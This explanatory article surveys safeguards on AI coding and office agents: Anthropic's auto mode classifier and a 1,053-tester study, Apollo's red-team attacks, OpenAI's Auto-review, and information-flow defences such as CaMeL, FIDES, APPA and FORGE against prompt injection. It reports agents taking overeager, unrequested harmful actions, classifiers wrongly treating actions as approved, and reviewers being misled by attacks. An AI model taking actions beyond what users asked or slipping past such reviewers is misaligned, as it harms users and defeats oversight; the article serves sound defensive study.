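In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One example is the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code). That request doesn't necessarily cover a force-push, which overwrites the history of changes on a shared server. The classifier could also treat a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one later.

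The same error could happen in the shop even if every account had the right limits. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to sort out a customer's complaint, and the assistant proposes a $900 refund. The manager is allowed to issue refunds of that size, so the assistant wouldn't be a confused deputy. But the manager might have had an apology and a voucher in mind, and checking the manager's rights can't show whether they agreed to a refund.

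Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This isn't surprising, because people who delegate a task expect the agent to work out some of the steps, and requiring explicit consent for each one would block a lot of useful work. Asking the user instead would bring back the prompts that auto mode was supposed to reduce.

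### The study of 1,053 testers

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully checked every action. Its August study suggests that few people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

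The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would barely have helped, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%. Letting them overrule the classifier with no further information would have been worse, because they approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. A prompt that explained why the classifier had objected might have changed many of those answers, but the study didn't test that.

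Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Even the early figure is low, so reducing the number of prompts wouldn't by itself make people like these good reviewers.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment where a bad command couldn't destroy their own code or their employer's data. The study also used obviously dangerous commands, which a model may recognise more easily than actions that are dangerous only because of something the user knows. Anthropic published no figures on how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study. The gap is so wide that these limitations probably don't account for all of it.

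Other evidence suggests that users approve many actions without much thought. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because most prompts are for safe commands that people should approve. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, but they evidently read it.

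### Evidence from real sessions and outside attackers

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

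This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*, including an engineer who switches out of auto mode to work on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work where a mistake causes serious harm, so they would look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good.

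Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

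The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and withheld attacks. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new version would catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught. The result on the withheld attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how many dangerous actions auto mode misses in normal use.

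### How Codex does it

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, the Guardian session described earlier decides on the request instead of the user. The table compares Auto-review with auto mode, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation from May.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that no allow-rule or project-folder exception covers | Those that would otherwise stop for a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
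| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews within one turn |
| After the limit | Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if there is none | Codex interrupts the turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. But it also has to read text that the agent or a stranger may have written. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same model and the same actions, so it isn't clear which design is better.

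The sandbox greatly reduces the number of reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration, based on OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person would get three requests instead of 720. But the reviewer never checks actions inside the sandbox, or calls to outside tools that the settings allow without approval. If the settings allowed calls to the shop's refund tool without approval, the $900 refund would go through without a review.

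The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved, so it rarely gets in people's way. The users may have clicked through without reading, so this figure doesn't measure whether the approvals were right. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager actions. Anthropic's figure in March was 83%, but its examples came from real sessions and may have been harder. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers misled the reviewer in some cases, and they don't expect such a system to provide guarantees.

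Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode directly with OpenAI's Auto-review. In July, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison is mainly evidence about the models, because they differed greatly even without a reviewer. The attack success rate without one averaged 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models, which left almost nothing for auto mode to catch, and was 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

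Anthropic has made the classifier the default, but OpenAI has not. OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, advises users to start with the mode that asks them for approval. In the desktop app, they have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

### When to ask a person

Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves can still make sense despite the tester study, because a person responsible for a system can know things about it that appear in no message or tool call, and may take more care than a paid tester. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident was judging a change to their own project.

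Vorwerck found three engineers who use auto mode for most of their work but keep some decisions for themselves. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a payroll software company, checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally approves Claude's reviews of colleagues' code. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts suggest that even keen users don't want auto mode to decide everything, but they are poor evidence of how well it works because Anthropic published them to promote the feature.

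Whether a second review by a person is worthwhile depends on how much is at stake. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful even though the classifier allowed it, d the probability that the person notices, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of interrupting the person. Asking is worth it if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one allowed action in 10,000 is harmful and an interruption costs $1. If the person notices 5% of the harmful actions, as the testers did with the commands that auto mode allowed, asking is worthwhile only when the possible loss is over $200,000. For someone who notices half of them, the threshold is $20,000. The threshold may be much lower for refunds, because false claims are probably much more common than disastrous commands. If one large refund in 100 is bad, it is worth asking a manager who notices half of the bad ones about any refund over $200.

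A company can also use a classifier to choose which actions a person reviews. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. OpenAI now does something similar with its Astra models. According to *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI may pause a conversation if the agent seems to have misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI tells users that a pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, but that they should review what it did. Using a classifier this way keeps interruptions low, but the person never gets to review actions that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

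### What the reviewer needs to know

A manager who receives the message "Assistant requests refund: $900. Allow?" knows no more than the payment system does. To judge the effect, the manager would need to know:

- which order and customer the refund is for, and whether the shop could get the money back
- who asked for it, in their own words
- where the assistant found the order number and the amount
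- what the shop has already refunded to this customer
- why a rule or classifier held the request

Software should take these facts from the login, the order database and the payment records wherever it can. If the assistant writes the manager's summary, it can leave out whatever makes the refund look doubtful, or repeat a false claim from a customer's email. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from its classifier to avoid the same problem.

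The facts that matter vary with the action. For a command that discards code changes, Anthropic now gives its classifier a list of the user's uncommitted work. For an upload, it checks whether the destination is public. Both facts would also be useful to a person, who would probably find them easier to judge than the command itself.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, proposes that every decision take into account the person, the agent, the running program, the task, the action, its target, the circumstances and the chain of delegation. This is sensible for an automatic policy, which can compare all eight instantly, but a person asked to read them all fifty times a day would soon stop. The approval prompt should therefore start with whatever makes the action unusual and keep the rest available.

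The system also needs a precise record of what the person approved, or a later check may apply the approval too broadly. In Codex, for example, when a user overrules Auto-review, the approval covers only the denied action, and only for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again with the user's decision as context, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Under the same rule, a manager's approval in the shop would cover one refund of $900 on one order, and the assistant would have to ask again before issuing another.

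## Tracking where data came from and what actions add up to

Reviewing every large payment doesn't limit what small payments add up to. Suppose the shop lets its assistant pay suppliers up to $100 at a time without review, but intends it to spend no more than $500 a day. One day the assistant makes ten payments of $90. A check of single payments correctly allows each one, but the total is $900. This can happen without anyone planning it, since ten clerks might each have asked for one payment.

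The per-call checks described earlier can't distinguish the tenth payment from the first if they receive only the account, the tool and the arguments. They also need a record of what the shop has already paid.

### Keeping a running total

Let S be the amount already paid today and a the amount of the next payment. The system allows the payment without review only if

a ≤ 100 and S + a ≤ 500.

The first five payments bring the total to $450. The sixth would bring it to $540, so the system holds it for a manager.

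This works only if every agent and tool that can spend money uses the same total. If each of two agents kept its own total, each could make five payments, and the shop would again have spent $900. The system also has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could read a total of $360 at the same time, each conclude that another $90 is fine, and bring the total to $540.

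The shop must also decide what counts toward the total and over what period. A payment in euros needs an exchange rate, and a credit to a customer's balance costs the shop money even though no payment leaves its account. If the total resets at midnight, the assistant can make five payments just before midnight and five just after, and stay within both days' limits. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent that, but the system would have to record the time of each payment.

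Spending totals can also be wrong when a payment's outcome is unclear. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system in which all the branches of an agent's work share one log of completed actions, and a trusted component can calculate spending from it. The log counts an action only when the tool reports success, so the total is too low if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The paper therefore recommends comparing the log with the service's own records or using idempotency keys.

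A running total limits the loss but doesn't identify which payments are bad. If the first five payments went to a fraudster and the sixth, for the electricity bill, pushed the total over the limit, the system would hold the electricity payment.

### Two gaps in current designs

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents' actions and name two as the main unresolved gaps. The first, runtime enforcement, requires a control independent of the model to check each call before it runs and to be able to refuse or change it. The second, aggregation bounds, requires the scope of the task to limit what an agent can learn by combining tools, in addition to any limits on each tool.

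Several research systems enforce rules at runtime, but no standard ensures that every call in every framework passes through such a check. The mechanism for aggregation bounds is itself missing. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against the seven requirements, and aggregation was the only requirement for which no family scored better than "partial". None of the three example deployments they assessed met that requirement at all. Two of the reviewers assigned the ratings from published work, so a company may have something better that it hasn't described.

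Their main concern is information, which is harder to limit than money because facts can't be added up like dollars. An assistant may have permission to read both a user's calendar and their location history. The calendar shows an appointment every second Tuesday, and the location history shows that the user spends those mornings at a cancer clinic. Together they reveal the likely diagnosis more clearly than either does alone, but adding up the two accesses would not show when the assistant had learned too much.

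Rules about what must happen before an action are easier to enforce. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records the messages, tool results and approvals that may have influenced each proposed action, including those from other agents. They tested it on a group of agents that must get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug safety data. The agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it, and their answers were correct in every run. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mostly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

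*Bounded Agents* (2026) also restricts combinations of actions. Its tests required different restrictions and a different way of classifying actions for each kind of work, such as banking or travel. Other systems that restrict combinations probably require similar effort, since someone has to decide which combinations are dangerous in each setting.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control keeps a running record of where data came from. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labeling the data an agent receives, carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call.

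A label usually has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the data comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines two items, the result is readable only by people who may read both, and it is trusted only if both items are.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are

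{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply. The check works even if nobody has attacked the agent and the model doesn't recognize that the figures are confidential.

Labels also allow rules about combinations. For example, Palumbo and colleagues describe a rule that blocks a message to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. Reading a stranger's document, opening a confidential file and sending an email can each be fine alone, so the rule blocks only an email that both the document and the file may have influenced.

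### One harmless task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from handling untrusted data. Suppose a manager asks the shop's assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Dana, a colleague.

1. A planning model receives the manager's request, without the emails, and writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Dana.
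2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the emails. Their text never reaches the planning model.
3. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter has kept track of where the summary came from. Before sending it, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows data from those emails to go to Dana.

A refund demand in a customer's email can't add a refund to the program. It could still affect what the second model writes, so Dana might get a misleading summary.

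CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and proposes a formally verified interpreter instead.

The bigger practical limitation is that the system writes the plan before it sees the data. The plan can include a condition, such as "if an email asks for a meeting, create a calendar entry", but an assistant asked to do whatever is on a to-do list has to read the list before deciding what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging work. The right steps depended on what the tools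 returned in only 5% of the office tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

### How FIDES differs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time and can use earlier results. FIDES hides a result from the planning model only if the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, for example by adding untrusted text to a conversation that has so far been trusted.

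For the same task, the planner first requests the emails. FIDES stores their untrusted text in variables and gives the planner the variables' names. The planner has a separate model summarise the text, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planner then sends that variable's contents to Dana. FIDES can allow this because trusted information determined both the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient, even though the message's content comes from untrusted emails. A separate rule can require that Dana be allowed to read the emails.

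If the next step depends on an email's content, the planner can query the separate model with a question that allows only certain answers, such as whether the email requests a meeting. The yes or no is still untrusted, but it can carry very little of an attacker's instructions, so the policy may let the planner use it.

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

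### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a standard agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful prompt injections in a separate test. The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged to be benchmark scoring errors.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
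|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Standard, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either agent. Under the same checks, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, on a simple average of the four areas, compared with 42% for the standard agent. The standard agent completed 84% without protection. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the variables more reliably and increased FIDES's lead to 16 percentage points.

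The zeros are partly due to the labeling, which marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from, and a field it wrongly marks as trusted gets no protection.

Palumbo and colleagues later applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, without FIDES's planner, and compared it with a more specific policy. The specific policy checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It can therefore allow a payment the user requested even after the agent has read untrusted text. With a simple built-in defence on in every case, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with no policy, 33.2% with FIDES's and 62.5% with the specific one. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time with no policy and less than 1% of the time with either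 policy. The specific policy recovered more than half of the task completion lost under FIDES's policy, which means that much of the loss came from how broad FIDES's policy was.

Enforcement can also improve an agent's work. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked an action that broke the airline's rules and the agent could then correct itself.

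AgentDojo has become less useful for measuring security. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their tests because current leading models resist its attacks without any defence. They instead tested three 2026 models on 20 longer office scenarios. With their system, APPA, agents completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Unprotected agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. APPA therefore reduced task completion by only a few percentage points here, although the 600 runs repeat the same 20 scenarios, which may not resemble a particular company's work.

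Two versions of FIDES did much worse in that test, completing 36% to 46% of tasks and letting attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs. The result is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for those versions and left out several of the scenarios' rules, such as who exactly may receive a document.

### When labels spread too far

The obvious objection to information-flow control is that labels only become more restrictive. After an agent reads one untrusted web page, the rest of its conversation is labeled untrusted, and it may lose permission to do anything important. This reduced the standard agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label is too restrictive to allow a call, reading more data cannot fix it.

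The best remedy is to keep the restrictive data out of the main conversation, which FIDES does with variables. APPA can start a temporary copy of the conversation, called a branch, to read the web page. Before the branch reads anything, the system fixes the form of its answer, for example a ticket number and a severity chosen from a short list. The main conversation receives only those values, and the system discards the rest of the branch. APPA's completion rate with one of the models fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without its suggestions for resolving a blocked call. No attacks succeeded in either case.

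A fixed form doesn't make the answer true. An angry customer's email could still lead the branch to rate a trivial complaint as severe, so the company has to decide whether to rely on such ratings for anything important. Many short answers together can also carry much more information than one, so a policy that accepts them may need its own running total.

Another approach is to label a model's output according to only the inputs that influenced it. This would permit more actions, but the system has to estimate which inputs those were, and a wrong estimate could remove a restriction that should have stayed.

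### Deciding when to lift a restriction

Some useful work will always require an exception to the rules, such as when a company eventually publishes its sales figures or a shop pays invoices from strangers. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested an agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that some kinds of task can't succeed unless someone relaxes the defences. Its design requires the developer to write each exception explicitly into the program.

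This brings back human approvals that automation was supposed to reduce, along with the risk of careless clicking described in the previous section, but labels can make the questions rarer and more specific. In Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a group chat, the agent may post without asking if only trusted information led to the tool call, or if everyone in the group is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the system asks a person for approval and identifies who would gain access. "Send the sales figures to Marco, who can't currently see them?" is much easier to answer well than "Allow this message?"

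The exception can also be narrow. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and leaves all labels unchanged, so permission to send Marco the figures doesn't let the agent send them to someone else later. The approver can still be wrong, whether it's a person, a fixed rule or another model.

### Programs that hide their effects

A check before a tool call relies on information about what the tool will do, and that information may be incomplete. The text of a shell command, for example, may not show which files a program will read or where it will send them. Even an ordinary tool can combine steps, like one in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check that used only the labels from before the call would allow this, because the agent hadn't read the ledger yet.

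To handle that case, APPA requires each tool to declare what data it will read, and calculates the resulting label before the call runs. It then checks the actual result before the model receives it. This second check protects the conversation if the declaration was wrong, but it can't recall an email that the call has already sent.

For shells, the tracking has to extend to the shell itself, as *Flowsh* (2026) does. In one set of tests, this made general knowledge tasks take 25% longer and use 55% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), while command-line tasks took 34% longer and used 24% more tokens. The slowdown and extra token use are noticeable, but many companies would accept them for an agent with access to customer data. FORGE can similarly cover a new channel if someone adds monitoring for that channel, but it provides no guarantee about programs that avoid the monitored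 channels.

Some leaks would remain even with every channel covered. If an agent creates a calendar entry only when a secret email asks for one, the entry reveals something about the email without copying a word of it. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would mean blocking almost all public actions after an agent had read anything secret. The full provenance tracking in Rajani and colleagues' 2016 proofs similarly blocked harmless programs. Accepting these small leaks seems reasonable for most offices, though perhaps not for an agent that handles a company merger.

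### Services that report no labels

Most existing services don't label their data, but a company can use cautious defaults until they do. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted, and those from tools that require a login as private. APPA instead marks data from an unlabelled tool as "unknown" and lets the agent keep working with it. If a sensitive action later depends on that data, APPA looks for an approved way to determine the label and refuses the action if there is none.

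Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's server for agents. Data from public code repositories is labeled "public" and "untrusted", and data from private ones "private" and "trusted". This rule is simple enough to automate, but it would also treat text as trusted if an employee copied it from a stranger into a private repository.

For services that don't label their data, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels before the data reaches the agent. Whoever sets it up must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that determines their labels, and write or choose a policy. A shop with sixty tools across its email, stock and payment systems would have to do this sixty times, or use cautious defaults and accept more blocked calls.
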